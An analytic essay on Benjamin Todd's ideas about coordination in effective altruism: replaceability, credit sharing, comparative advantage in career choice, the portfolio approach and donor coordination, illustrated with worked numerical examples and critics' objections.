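# Benjamin Todd on coordination: comparative advantage, portfolio thinking and shared infrastructure in doing good

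## Single-player thinking and why Todd rejects it

Effective altruism is a project and community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours, a charity in that community named after the number of hours in an average working life, advises people on choosing careers that do the most good. Benjamin Todd co-founded the charity and, according to 80,000 Hours, led it for ten years before stepping down as chief executive. His work on coordination deals with a problem that the charity's early advice helped create. If thousands of people each look for the act that does the most good while taking everyone else's choices as given, the group may do less good than it could.

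Todd developed the argument over about two and a half years. *The value of coordination* (2016) distinguished a "single player" from a "multiplayer" way of judging one's impact. He expanded on the theme in a 2017 conference talk, *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, and in research notes published in August 2018, *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*. His fullest statement, *Doing good together*, was published on 21 September 2018 and superseded the 2016 post. 80,000 Hours has edited the article since, so the current text is not always evidence of what Todd thought in 2018. An example about a funding gap at the Future of Humanity Institute now refers to the Global Priorities Institute instead. The funder Open Philanthropy now appears as Coefficient Giving, a name it adopted only in 2025, and a warning about scandals has an added note that it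 dates from 2017.

### The argument and its premises

Single-player thinking means choosing the best act on the assumption that what everyone else does stays fixed. It can lead people to misjudge their impact because it ignores how others respond. Todd gives the example of a research institute that is short of $100,000. A donor who assumes her gift will add its full amount to the institute's work overestimates her impact, because other donors would probably have closed the gap in time. If she instead assumes that the others will give anyway and her gift adds nothing, she underestimates her impact, because her gift frees their money for something else and saves the institute's leaders some weeks of fundraising.

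Todd's argument depends on four premises, though he does not number them. The first two are that members of the community respond to one another and that what they do instead is valuable by your standards. If both hold, a calculation of your impact that ignores these responses is wrong. The claim that people should plan together also requires that members differ in skills or knowledge, so that they can gain from a swap, and that the gain outweighs the effort of arranging it.

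Todd acknowledges that responsiveness, the degree to which other people change what they do because of what you do, is not universal. He says you can treat others' actions as fixed when your act is too small to affect them or when they do not care what you do. His example is donors who give out of emotional attachment. You can predict where their money will go and fund the best thing they leave out. In its 2018 notes, 80,000 Hours treated responsiveness as a matter of degree that depends on how well news of the community's needs spreads, whether people act on it, and whether they agree about what is best. Todd judged the effective altruism community "at least somewhat responsive", more so over years than over weeks, but this is an insider's impression and he offers no measurement. The best-documented case in his writings is small. *The value of coordination* describes what happened when 80,000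 Hours hired Rob Wiblin as a researcher. Wiblin left his post running the Centre for Effective Altruism, a colleague gave half his time to filling it, and the colleague's own project then had to look for a new director. The case shows that people respond within a handful of organisations that know each other well, but not whether a few thousand strangers would.

Todd supports the premise about values by pointing out that most members care about welfare, including that of animals, and give some weight to future generations. He also argues from humility that if people much like you think something is valuable, you have some reason to think so too. These points narrow disagreement but don't remove it, because two people can agree entirely that welfare matters and still differ tenfold in their estimates of how much malaria nets do for it compared with research on artificial intelligence. Agreement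 also helps make a community responsive, so a split over priorities weakens both premises.

Nobody is likely to dispute that members differ in skills and knowledge. A donor who knows charity A well and a donor who knows charity B well can share what they know, and both will choose better. The argument has the least support on how difficult coordination is. Todd acknowledges that people must find partners, check that promises were kept, and trust one another, and that all of this gets harder as a community grows. He replies that a shared aim makes coordination easier, because someone who wants you to succeed does not need anything in return. He calls this a speculation and notes that most formal research on coordination has studied selfish agents.

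### A new rule, or a correct counterfactual?

Economists and effective altruists advise people to think at the margin, which means asking what one more unit of effort or money would add. Todd does not reject this advice, but says that "you need to be careful to define the right margin", meaning one that includes other people's reactions. On this reading, single-player thinking gets the counterfactual wrong by assuming that other people's behavior stays the same. Your impact is the difference between the world in which you act and the world in which you do not, and other people may behave differently in the two. Much of what Todd offers is therefore a more complete forecast, along with rules of thumb for people who cannot work one out.

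There is a kind of case that a better forecast does not settle. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, takes an example from Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 apiece. If a half-funded P produces nothing, the totals are these:

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives to P** | 15 | 10 |
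| **Alice gives to Q** | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to fund P, she does best to fund it too, and Bob can reason the same way about her. Each then makes the correct choice given the other's, but the world gets 15 units when it could have had 20. Parfit (1984) had already described this structure in *Reasons and Persons*. As a remedy, he added the principle that someone who has done the best act available to them, given what others did, has not necessarily done what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded it to do so if they could.

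Persuading people has consequences, so if Alice counts it among her options, she is still reasoning about counterfactuals. She has only noticed an option that she would miss with single-player thinking. In 2016, Todd was not very worried about such cases. He thought that people who can talk to each other will usually settle on the better outcome, and that the main danger is that nobody knows it exists. This suggests that he does not change the standard of right action, but adds options and insists on a fuller forecast of what follows from each.

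### Replaceability and freed-up resources

Replaceability, one of the ideas with which 80,000 Hours began, is the extent to which someone else would have done the job or made the gift if you had not. If a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held her post and saved most of the same patients, so her choice of career probably saves far fewer than a hundred extra lives. Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) reports that William MacAskill, who set up 80,000 Hours with Todd, once applied the same reasoning to harm, holding that the harm a banker does is morally irrelevant because another banker would have done it anyway. He and his colleagues later backed away from this view, partly because an extra applicant probably does raise the number of bankers. In July 2015, 80,000 Hours retreated from replaceability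 more generally in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, arguing that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute.

Two years later Todd apologised. The simple analysis had led many people to think that they should earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, rather than work for charities. Todd told his audience that this was "partly our fault for talking loosely about the simple analysis of replaceability". He now saw two faults in the analysis. One was that if you don't take a job, the charity may not fill it at all. Charities told him of posts they had long failed to fill, and donors had money waiting, so an organisation that found a good enough candidate could raise the money for the salary and hire them. Hiring one such candidate therefore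 didn't displace another. This holds only while money is easier to find than people, and in Todd's rough survey of twelve organisations, the animal charities already reported that money was harder to find.

The other fault was to ignore freed-up resources, meaning what the person you displaced, or the donor you saved from giving, goes on to do instead. Todd knew of a case in which someone declined a job because he or she seemed replaceable, and somebody else had to leave a similarly important job to take it. His corrected formula, in *Doing good together*, has three terms:

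impact = value of the opportunity − the share of that value that would have happened anyway + value of freed-up resources

If *V* is the value of the opportunity, *p* is the probability that Bob would have taken it if Amy had not, and *b* is the value of Bob's next-best act, then the value of Amy taking the opportunity is *V* − *pV* + *pb*. The last term is *pb* because Amy frees Bob only in the cases where he would otherwise have taken the opportunity. She should compare the result with the value of her own next-best act.

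An invented example shows how much the result depends on that last term. The job is worth 10 whether Amy or Bob does it, and Bob would take it with probability 0.8. His next-best act is worth 7, and Amy's is worth 6.

| What Amy assumes about Bob | Sum | Impact | Beats her alternative of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what he does next | 10 − 8 | 2 | No |
| He does something worth 7 | 10 − 8 + 5.6 | 7.6 | Yes |
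| He does something worth nothing to her | 10 − 8 + 0 | 2 | No |

Amy declines on the single-player sum and accepts on the full sum. Comparing their combined output if she accepts with their combined output if she declines confirms that the full sum is right. If she accepts, she produces 10 and Bob 7, for a total of 17. If she declines, she produces 6, and Bob produces 10 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2, for an expected total of 15.4. Accepting therefore produces 1.6 more in expectation, which is exactly 7.6 minus 6.

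Amy should again turn the job down if she considers Bob's alternative worthless, for example because he would move into a job she thinks pointless. Todd accepts that with an unaligned Bob you can drop the third term and return to the simple analysis. With these numbers, Amy should accept whenever Bob's next-best act is worth more than 5 to her. The probability of replacement matters much less than people tend to think. With *b* at 7, raising *p* from 0 to 1 lowers Amy's impact only from 10 to 7. At *p* = 1 her impact equals the value of Bob's alternative, so whether she should take the job depends on which of them has the better alternative.

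The formula becomes more complicated if Bob's next job also has other applicants. Suppose that Carol would have taken it with probability 0.8, and that her own next-best act is worth 3. Freeing Bob then adds 7 − 5.6 + 2.4, or 3.8, instead of 7. Amy's total falls to 2 + (0.8 × 3.8), or 5.04, so she should decline. Todd described such chains in 2017 and called their analysis an unsolved problem. He said a chain stops either at a job that would have stayed empty or at the best opportunity nobody else was going to take, so even a fully replaceable Amy adds one more person at the community's margin. That is reassuring only if the marginal opportunity is worth more than what Amy would have done otherwise. The third term is so hard to estimate that 80,000 Hours leaves it out of its own impact evaluations to be conservative. When it counts the people it has led to pledge a tenth of their income through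 the charity Giving What We Can, it excludes those whom other groups would have persuaded anyway, and adds nothing for the time it saved those groups.

### Who gets the credit

If Amy's impact depends on Bob, one might ask how much of the good belongs to each. In Todd's example, GiveWell researches charities and The Life You Can Save promotes them. Together they bring in $10 of donations, but if either were missing, the total would be zero. Each spends $6 and tells its donors that it made a difference of $10. Each therefore looks like a good investment, although together they spent $12 to raise $10.

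Todd rightly argues that individual shares of credit can add up to more than 100 per cent. In *The value of coordination* he imagines Amy giving a drowning person CPR while Bob calls the ambulance. If either had been absent, the person would have died, so each made the whole difference. Parfit had already made the same point with an example in which four people, and only those four, can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If she credits herself with a quarter of the hundred, she will count 25 lives against 50 and leave, and fifty more people will die than if she had stayed. She should count the full hundred. Parfit says each of the others can count it too, because each saves the hundred with the help of the rest.

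The $12 case goes wrong because each donor takes the other organisation's work as given, which is single-player thinking again. That assumption is correct if GiveWell has already done its research and would have done it regardless. The research cost is then sunk, so a donor should pay up to $10 for the promotion. But when neither organisation has spent anything yet, and each will go ahead only if the other does, Todd advises treating them as one unit and funding neither, because together they would cost $12 and produce $10 of benefit. GiveWell used to do something similar for malaria nets, by counting the costs of every group involved. However, this method hides real opportunities to draw in money that another group would have spent on something worse. Todd doubts that serious overpayment is common, since many organisations already discount their claims heavily. Giving What We Can, for instance,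 has assumed that about 70 per cent of pledged money would have gone to charity anyway.

Pooling the two settles whether to pay, but not how to divide the payment. In 2016 Todd had suggested giving credit in proportion to skill. By 2018 he had considered and disliked splitting it equally, by bargaining power or by cost, and relied instead on judgement about how significant each contribution was. He objected that an equal split depends on how one counts the contributors. If The Life You Can Save were counted as two teams, both necessary, its share would rise from $5 to about $6.67 although nothing else had changed. He also mentioned Shapley values, a method from game theory, but did not evaluate them.

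A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join. With two parties there are two orders, and whoever comes second adds the whole $10, so each averages $5. With GiveWell and two necessary teams there are six orders, and each party comes last in two of them, so each gets $3.33 and the two teams together get $6.67. Shapley values therefore give the equal split here, and Todd's objection to that split applies to them too. Sempere, who defends Shapley values, concedes that results change with how agents are grouped. In his invented example, a non-profit sends vaccination reminders at a cost of $0.40 per vaccination if the Indian government counts as one agent, and $2.20 if it counts as ten.

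Sempere favors Shapley values because the shares always sum to the total and equivalent parties get equal credit. The second property helps in cases like the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, so neither made a counterfactual difference, but Shapley values give each of them half the credit. Sempere's claim that people should also choose acts by their Shapley value is harder to accept. It works for Alice and Bob while both are undecided, since 10 is more than a half share of 15. But if Bob has already paid for half of P and Alice still compares 7.5 with 10, she will fund Q, which does less good than completing P. She can avoid this by treating Bob's payment as fixed, but then she is the only agent left, and Sempere notes that a single agent's Shapley value is the same as her counterfactual impact.

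Donors also can't rely on these shares to decide what to fund. If the research and the promotion cost $6 each, donors who compare that cost with their $5 share correctly decline. But if the research costs $7 and the promotion $1, the pair is worth funding, because it produces $10 of value for $8. The research donor still declines, because $7 is more than their $5 share, and nothing happens. Treating the two as one unit gives the right answer in both cases. Shapley values may still be a reasonable way to assign praise or prizes afterward.

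### The charge of individualism

Todd developed these ideas partly in answer to critics. Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*, called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". She wrote that its calculations presuppose that everyone else will carry on as usual, and that it tacitly assumes the individual, not the community, class or state, is the proper object of moral theory. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, replied that this is as it should be. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote, and each person has to choose against "the background of what others will in fact do". He argued that some people can work on institutions while others relieve poverty directly, and that nobody condemns a doctor for treating war victims when he might have been working to abolish the war's causes.

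McMahan's phrase about the background can mean what others will do regardless of my choice, or what they will do given my choice. Only the first reading justifies single-player thinking. Todd quoted McMahan and Srinivasan in his 2017 talk and agreed with McMahan that people control only their own acts. He also granted that Srinivasan had a point. People who keep asking which individual act has the most impact may overlook acts that would have had more, such as those that work by helping others.

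In a talk that EA Global posted in November 2017 as *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished collectivism from coordination. She defines collectivism as the claim that we must think of groups as agents in their own right, in a way that does not reduce to thinking about their members. The coordination claim is only that some of the best ways of doing good involve several agents deliberately acting together. Greaves accepts the need for coordination but denies that a picture containing only individual agents leaves out anything fundamental. Todd relies only on the coordination claim. He does advise members to view their community "more like a single entity", but he uses this idea to work out what individuals such as Amy or Bob should do.

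Srinivasan's complaint was also about subject matter, and correcting the calculations does less to answer that part of it. Coordination among people who already share an aim is very different from the politics of classes and states. Todd's 2016 model of systemic change multiplies the value of the change by how much your effort raises its probability, and he conceded that this probability is very hard to estimate once other people's choices depend on yours.

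## Comparative advantage: who should take which job

If Amy is fully replaceable by Bob, her decision only determines which of them is free to do something else. Todd uses comparative advantage to work out how to assign the two of them to two jobs. The term comes from economics, where David Ricardo used it to explain why Britain and Portugal could both gain by trading cloth for wine, even if one of them made both goods more cheaply. Todd uses it in a different sense, and applying the two senses to his own numbers leads to opposite recommendations.

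In the 2018 notes for 80,000 Hours, Todd starts from personal fit, which he defines as how productive you would be in a job over the long term, compared with the average of the people likely to take it. Relative fit is how good you would be at the job compared with other members of your community. A programmer who is better than most programmers has good personal fit with software engineering, but her relative fit may be poor if her community has many excellent programmers. Your comparative advantage, in Todd's sense, is the job in which you add the most, given the other members' best placements. He contrasts it with "single-player advantage", the job in which you would have the most impact if you ignored coordination.

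### Carlie and Dave

Todd imagines two people who are each choosing between research and outreach. The numbers are units of good done.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| **Carlie** | 2 | 7 |
| **Dave** | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have unlimited places, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11, and they don't need to coordinate. If each job has room for only one person, the total is 7 + 1 = 8 with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, and 2 + 4 = 6 if they swap. Dave should therefore do research, even though Carlie is better at research than he is and he is better at outreach than at research.

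Todd explains the result by noting that Carlie would lose 5 units by moving from outreach to research, while Dave would lose only 3. The textbook test compares ratios instead of differences. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* illustrates it with apples and oranges: a very productive person may grow both in less time, but the less productive person will still give up less of one fruit to grow the other. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave gives up 4, so by this test Carlie has the comparative advantage in research and Dave has it in outreach. Todd notes that Dave is 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 per cent as productive in outreach, but he treats this as a fact about Dave's personal fit, whereas an economist would call it Dave's comparative advantage.

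Which test to use depends on how the two outputs combine. Todd adds them, so comparing differences identifies the assignment with the larger total. But research may do no good if nobody hears about it, and outreach may have nothing to offer without research behind it. Suppose the good done is research multiplied by outreach. Putting Dave in outreach then gives 2 × 4 = 8 and putting Carlie there gives 7 × 1 = 7, so the textbook assignment is now better.

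In an appendix, Todd also multiplies the outputs, yet he still finds that Dave should do research. This is because the appendix gives Dave 3 for outreach where the main text gives him 4, and 2 × 3 is less than 7. Dave should do research under both rules if his outreach is worth less than 3.5, and outreach under both if it is worth more than 6. Between those values, adding favours research and multiplying favours outreach. In the example from Todd's 2017 talk, Charlie produces 2 in research and 1 in outreach, Dora produces 10 and 2, and both rules put Charlie in outreach. In real organisations people seldom know which rule applies, so even someone who knew exactly how good everyone was at everything might not know who should do what.

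### Earning to give as a case of complementarity

Two kinds of work are complementary when more of one makes the other more valuable. Todd's simplest example is a group that needs events to market and marketing to bring people to them. Money and labor are also complementary, and Todd shows the consequences with an example about earning to give. A community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, but with different figures from before. Each person can work directly on a problem or earn money to pay others to do so, and each direct worker costs $2.

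| | Value produced in direct work | Money donated when earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| **Each Carlie** | 3 | $4 |
| **Each Dave** | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for 30 Carlies to produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, because they can earn more than the Daves, they raise $80. That pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce 60 units. Choosing the highest earners to earn to give would therefore reduce the community's output by a third.

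The textbook test gives the right answer here. For each unit of direct work, a Carlie gives up $1.33 in donations and a Dave gives up $2, so Carlies have the comparative advantage in direct work. Todd's comparison of differences would not work directly, because donations are measured in dollars and direct work in units of good, and we would first have to decide what a dollar is worth.

Todd thought that many people misjudged their comparative advantage. They decided to earn to give because they could earn a lot, without comparing themselves with others who might do either earning to give or direct work. He knew of people in direct work who could have donated more than $500,000 a year, so even a very high earner might belong in direct work. He saw similar mistakes among analytical people who chose research over operations, the administrative and management work that keeps an organisation running.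 They compared themselves with the public, although many members of their community were just as analytical.

### When comparative advantage matters

Todd gives three conditions under which your comparative advantage is likely to differ from your single-player advantage. Jobs must either complement each other or have diminishing returns, meaning each additional worker in a job adds less than the one before. The community must respond to your choices, and its members' skills must be poorly matched to its needs. If a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, and half its members are best suited to each, everyone can follow personal fit. If 70 per cent are best suited to research, some of the surplus should do operations instead.

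A commenter on D_M_x's *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018) objected that people who share the same aims don't need the concept. On this view, each should do whatever adds most at the margin, and two people can gain from a trade only if their values differ or one of them has made a mistake. According to another comment in the same discussion, Todd's kind of case arises only when jobs are few. A second person in a one-person job may add nothing, but if a community already has 99 operations staff, the hundredth will be worth about as much as the ninety-ninth. In Ricardo's theory, by contrast, the gains from trade remain when the quantities are large. Todd partly conceded the point in his notes, where he was unsure how much comparative advantage matters in large populations and thought it might matter more in small groups and teams.

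The objection is right that nobody in a large community needs to strike a deal, but people still need to know what is scarce. Suppose there are many Carlies and many Daves, with the abilities in the first table, and research is so scarce that one unit is worth 3.7 units of outreach. A Carlie can do research worth 2 × 3.7 = 7.4 units of outreach, or 7 units of outreach directly, and so chooses research. A Dave can do research worth 3.7 units of outreach, or 4 units directly, and so stays in outreach. Each considers only the marginal value of their own work, yet they reach the textbook assignment, with the Carlies in research. Todd's conclusion that Dave should move therefore holds when two people compete for one place in each job, but it may be reversed in a field with hundreds of jobs.

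Responsiveness can also be put into numbers. Todd points out that if Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research, where she adds 2. Between this case and full coordination there is a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that Dave moves to research if Carlie chooses outreach. If he moves, the total is 8. If he stays and keeps the only place, it is 4. Carlie can be sure of a total of 6 by choosing research herself, so she should choose outreach only if

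8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6

which requires *p* to be greater than one half. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Dave will adapt, outreach gives an expected total of only 5.2. Advice to follow your comparative advantage can therefore do harm in a community that is only "somewhat responsive", which is how Todd described effective altruism.

### How people can estimate their relative fit

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague named Matt were able to work out their comparative advantage by talking to each other. Both were thinking of running the organisation, and both were thinking of earning to give to fund it. They concluded that Matt had the higher earning potential and that Todd would run the charity better. Matt earned to give, became one of 80,000 Hours' largest early donors, and gave several other new charities their first money. Todd said that if both had earned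 to give, 80,000 Hours would not have existed, and if both had worked there, it would have grown more slowly for lack of funds.

Todd thinks he might have had more impact by earning to give if he had ignored Matt, so the case does show coordination changing a decision. It is weaker evidence for the more surprising claim that someone should take a job his colleague would do better, because each man took the job he was better at than the other. The conditions for coordination were also unusually good, since two friends with the same aim were choosing between the same two jobs.

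Most people do not know who else might take a job, so Todd suggests that applicants ask the hiring manager how much they would contribute, how much the other candidates would contribute, and what those candidates would do if turned down. To put a figure on the answers, he suggests asking how large an annual donation the organisation would value as much as having the applicant on staff.

That figure is easy to misuse. In an invented example, an employer would give up Amy for $200,000 a year and Bob for $170,000. Amy could donate $120,000 a year by earning to give, and Bob could donate $80,000. The total is $290,000 if Bob takes the job and Amy earns to give, but $280,000 if they change places, even though Amy is worth more in the job than she could donate. This is because her lead over Bob is $30,000 in the job and $40,000 in earning to give. Amy needs all four numbers to see this, and the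 employer can reliably supply only two.

The employers' figures also had problems. In surveys in 2017 and 2018, leaders of effective altruist organisations typically said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Readers asked why the same organisations were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...*, answered that the question was about people who were already trained and trusted. Senior staff still have to find and manage a future hire, who may not work out. An organisation with no good use for more money would also readily give up a large donation. The person who wrote the survey question called its framing "probably a mistake". The charity advised readers that such jobs were good ones to aim for, with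 a solid back-up plan.

Surveys of skills can also help people identify their comparative advantage. If a skill is scarce among members and organisations need it, someone who has it may have a comparative advantage in using it. When Todd wrote his notes, 80,000 Hours surveyed what organisations needed but not what members could do. He relied on the impression that software engineers, mathematicians and philosophers were common and that operations skills were in short supply. He warned that people tend to compare themselves with their friends, so someone whose friends are all unusually good at a skill may wrongly conclude that it is common.

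Needs and skills also change while people train. A commenter on D_M_x's post imagined a person, C, who is 50 per cent better than D at operations and 75 per cent better at research. C goes into operations because it is short of people, and D does research. Then E, who is better than C at operations, arrives, but by now C cannot easily switch to research. Todd anticipated this difficulty in his notes. He expected a growing community to become more like the general population, so he favored skills that are rare in both.

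People can also become good at things. In *Some stories about comparative advantage* (2014), Ben Kuhn recalled running a student effective altruism group, though he considered himself far from the best fit. Its early events had so little continuity that people had no reason to come. The board later grew to six or eight people, and he was glad he had ignored his comparative advantage. If no better organiser was available, however, he may not have ignored it by Todd's definition.

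Todd's working advice is modest. You should rank your options by single-player advantage and adjust the ranking only as far as you have evidence about other people. His notes offer a formula, with a warning that it is only a rough one:

impact over the long term = (personal fit + relative fit) × (potential impact of the role + potential career capital)

Career capital means the skills, connections and credentials that will help you later. Personal fit stays in the formula because people who are good at their work achieve more and are more likely to stick with it, and because the community may not respond to what they do. The underlying rule, which 80,000 Hours gave in 2016, is to put more weight on comparative advantage the better a community coordinates. The formula does not include that weight, and nobody has measured what it should be. In its September 2018 article, 80,000 Hours still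 wrote of relative fit that "we remain uncertain about exactly how to factor it in".

### A hiring manager's objection

Four years later Ben West, a recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022) that the concept was doing more harm than good. Prospective employees had told him that they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, so they should stay where they were and leave his jobs to others. West replied that they had considered the supply of labour but not the demand for it. The world may need a middling graphic designer at one organisation more than a superb database specialist at another. He added that only the hiring manager is likely to know who else has applied, so people should apply and let the manager choose.

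A reader, Tejas Subramaniam, supported the point with an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, while his neighbor Kaitlyn would need four. But James could earn $30,000 from a commercial in those two hours, and Kaitlyn could earn only $50 in her four, so she should mow the lawn. Subramaniam added that this would hold even if James were the best in the world at mowing and just one of many celebrities who film commercials.

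Todd had already accepted most of this. He considers the value of the job as well as the person's skill, so someone brilliant at work nobody needs has no comparative advantage in it. He tells people to consult hiring managers, and he says the idea is easiest to apply when two people who know each other compare the same two jobs. West agrees that it applies in that case but thinks the case is rare. They disagree about whether people should use the concept at all when choosing their own jobs. West draws on his experience with applicants and Todd on his experience giving advice, but neither counted how often the concept misled people.

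If Carlie applies for the outreach job, she no longer has to guess whether Dave will adapt. If he applies too, the manager will presumably hire her, and even if Dave then does nothing useful, the total is 7, which is more than the 6 she could secure by doing research. But if both also apply for the research job, that manager will prefer her too, since she would produce 2 and Dave only 1. If each manager just wants the best candidate, their choices won't settle which job she should take. Someone has to notice that taking Dave instead would lose outreach 3 units but research only 1. Todd says that some managers do consider this and are reluctant to hire a person who could do far more elsewhere. But in a February 2026 post, *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA*, a job seeker reported having hoped that effective altruists would be better than others at matching people to jobs, but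 finding them "not much better".

### Swapping causes

Carlie and Dave agree about what is good, but D_M_x, whom other forum users call Denise, extended comparative advantage to people who disagree. In her example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks artificial intelligence matters far more but has trained in economics and campaigned for farm animals. If each works on the other's preferred cause, each cause gets the person who is better at helping it.

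To see what the trade requires, suppose that each woman produces 10 units in the field that suits her and 4 in the field she cares about, and that neither values the other's cause. The table shows how much animal work gets done, which is the only work Allison values.

| | Bettina works on animals | Bettina works on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Allison works on AI** | 10 | 0 |
| **Allison works on animals** | 14 | 4 |

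Both do better by swapping than by following their convictions, because each gets 10 units of what she values instead of 4. But whatever Bettina does, Allison gets 4 more units by working on animals, and Bettina likewise gets 4 more by working on the cause she favors. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each gains by breaking the agreement, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. D_M_x suspected that the community was stuck in this position, with people refusing to work on causes they do not favor because they know that others will refuse too.

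People need less trust in each other when their values are closer. If Allison thinks a unit of AI work is worth more than 0.4 units of animal work, she should switch whether or not Bettina does, because she can produce 10 units of AI work but only 4 of animal work. One commenter on the post had made such a choice, working on biological risks while thinking AI was the bigger danger, and argued that such moves are easier within a broad cause than between causes. People who think their own cause is a thousand times more important will move only if they get something in return.

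Such a bargain is hard to enforce because careers are slow to reverse. Someone who gives up meat in exchange for another person's donations can start eating it again if the donations stop, but someone who has spent five years becoming an expert in a field she does not care about cannot easily get those years back. Another commenter therefore advised that leaving should be about equally hard for both parties. If Allison gains management experience that she can use anywhere and Bettina gains knowledge useful only in farming, Allison can leave more easily.

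D_M_x thought that direct exchanges would seldom be practical, and suggested that a donor could compensate for a switch by giving to the cause the person had left. This would still require trust, because the donor could stop making monthly payments, or the worker could leave after the donor had given the full amount. People who switched might also struggle to stay motivated. D_M_x thought they could learn to care about a new cause, since many effective altruists had already changed causes. The commenter who worked on biological risks was more doubtful, having struggled to stay motivated in public health while believing that other work mattered more.

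## The portfolio approach, shared infrastructure and norms

A community with thousands of members cannot compare every possible assignment of people to jobs, as it could with two people and two jobs. Todd therefore suggests a rougher procedure called the portfolio approach, a name he takes from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. You first list the opportunities above the community bar, meaning those valuable enough to be worth filling by someone in the community. You then work out which spread of people over those opportunities would do the most good. Finally, you ask how you can best move the community towards that spread over the coming years.

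This procedure gives the same answer as single-player thinking if nobody else would ever move, but if others would move, it also covers jobs that someone would have filled without you. Todd expects a real community to fall between these extremes.

### Specialising, exploring and spreading out

People who plan alone have reason to stay flexible so that they can fill whatever gaps others leave, but if everyone does this, the community gets many generalists and few experts. Todd's example of someone who specialised instead is Greg Lewis, a doctor who thought artificial intelligence might be a more important problem but went to work on pandemics, where the community had few people with his training. 80,000 Hours admits that it contributed to the shortage of experts by promoting "flexible career capital", which encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering. Todd suggests "one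 or two more steps" towards specialisation, such as several extra years of training. The advice assumes that the community can't easily hire experts later. Todd thought hiring them would be difficult in fields such as policy, where few existing specialists shared the community's outlook and newcomers took years to earn its trust.

Information is also worth more to a group, because a person who discovers a promising problem can tell others, who can then work on it too. In 2018, Todd said that as a "very rough rule of thumb" he would put 5 to 30 per cent of the community's resources into gaining information, through research or by trying new approaches. Among 3,000 dedicated members, that is 150 to 900 people. He guessed that the real number was lower, though he had no count, and he doubted that enough people would be good at such work.

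The main argument for spreading people across areas is diminishing returns. The first $10 million spent on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, probably achieves more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. A community should therefore send people to the best area until the next person would add more in the second best, and so on. Todd adds that visible successes in fields such as global health improve the community's reputation, and that expertise in several fields gives it more options later. Weighing all this, he guessed at the following spread, which the last column applies to 3,000 people.

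| Kind of work | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% | 1,200 |
| The one or two next most effective areas | 23% | 690 |
| Research into which problems matter most | 12% | 360 |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% | 450 |
| Areas with a high probability of success | 10% | 300 |

Todd warned that each figure could move by 10 points or more, so the 12 per cent could be 2 per cent. The figures assume that everyone agrees on the priorities and that each area can absorb similar numbers of people. If returns fall much faster in AI safety than in global health as more people join, most people might belong in global health even if AI safety is the better place to start.

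Todd gave no data on how fast returns fall, but his figures can be checked against a simple model. Suppose that each doubling of the people in an area adds the same amount of good. The ideal share for each area is then proportional to its importance. A split of 40 and 23 per cent would be right if the top area were about 1.7 times as important as a single runner-up, or 3.5 times as important as each of two. If it were a hundred times as important as its only rival, it should get 99 per cent of the people. Todd also calls the discovery that some actions have far more impact than others the "crucial realisation" of effective altruism. If he thinks problem areas differ as widely, most of the spread of people across areas must come from exploration, compromise and reputation, which are harder to quantify than diminishing returns.

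Gavin and Jan reach a similar conclusion in *We can do better than argmax*, arguing from uncertainty about which option is best. They use "argmax" to mean putting everything into the top option. They prefer to divide resources according to confidence in each option, especially when a community works together. An individual still has only one career, so she has to look for what the community lacks. Todd thought the community probably had not yet put enough people into its top areas for returns there to fall to the level of other areas. If so, the portfolio approach and single-player thinking would send many people to the same areas.

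### Donors who wait for each other

Donors face a similar problem. Many try to be the donor of last resort, who gives only where nobody else will. Waiting seems safe to each donor, because someone else may fill the gap and, if nobody does, the donor can still fill it later. But if everyone waits, charity leaders spend more time fundraising and have to keep larger reserves. As 80,000 Hours noted in 2016, charities then also have reason to hide their reserves and inflate their targets, for example by asking for $100 when they need $30.

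A charity can also go unfunded when no donor delays giving. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors with the same favorite charity but different second choices. Each gives to their second choice, expecting the other to fund the favorite, so the favorite gets nothing.

Todd recommends two rules. The first is the fair-share rule, under which donors who agree that a charity deserves funding divide the gap in proportion to their total giving that year. If the gap is $100 and two donors give $200 and $100 in total, they contribute about $67 and $33. The smaller donor could save $33 by pretending to have no interest in the charity, so this rule works only among people who are honest about what they want to fund. The second rule is that nobody should provide more than half of a charity's budget, so that it doesn't depend on one person.

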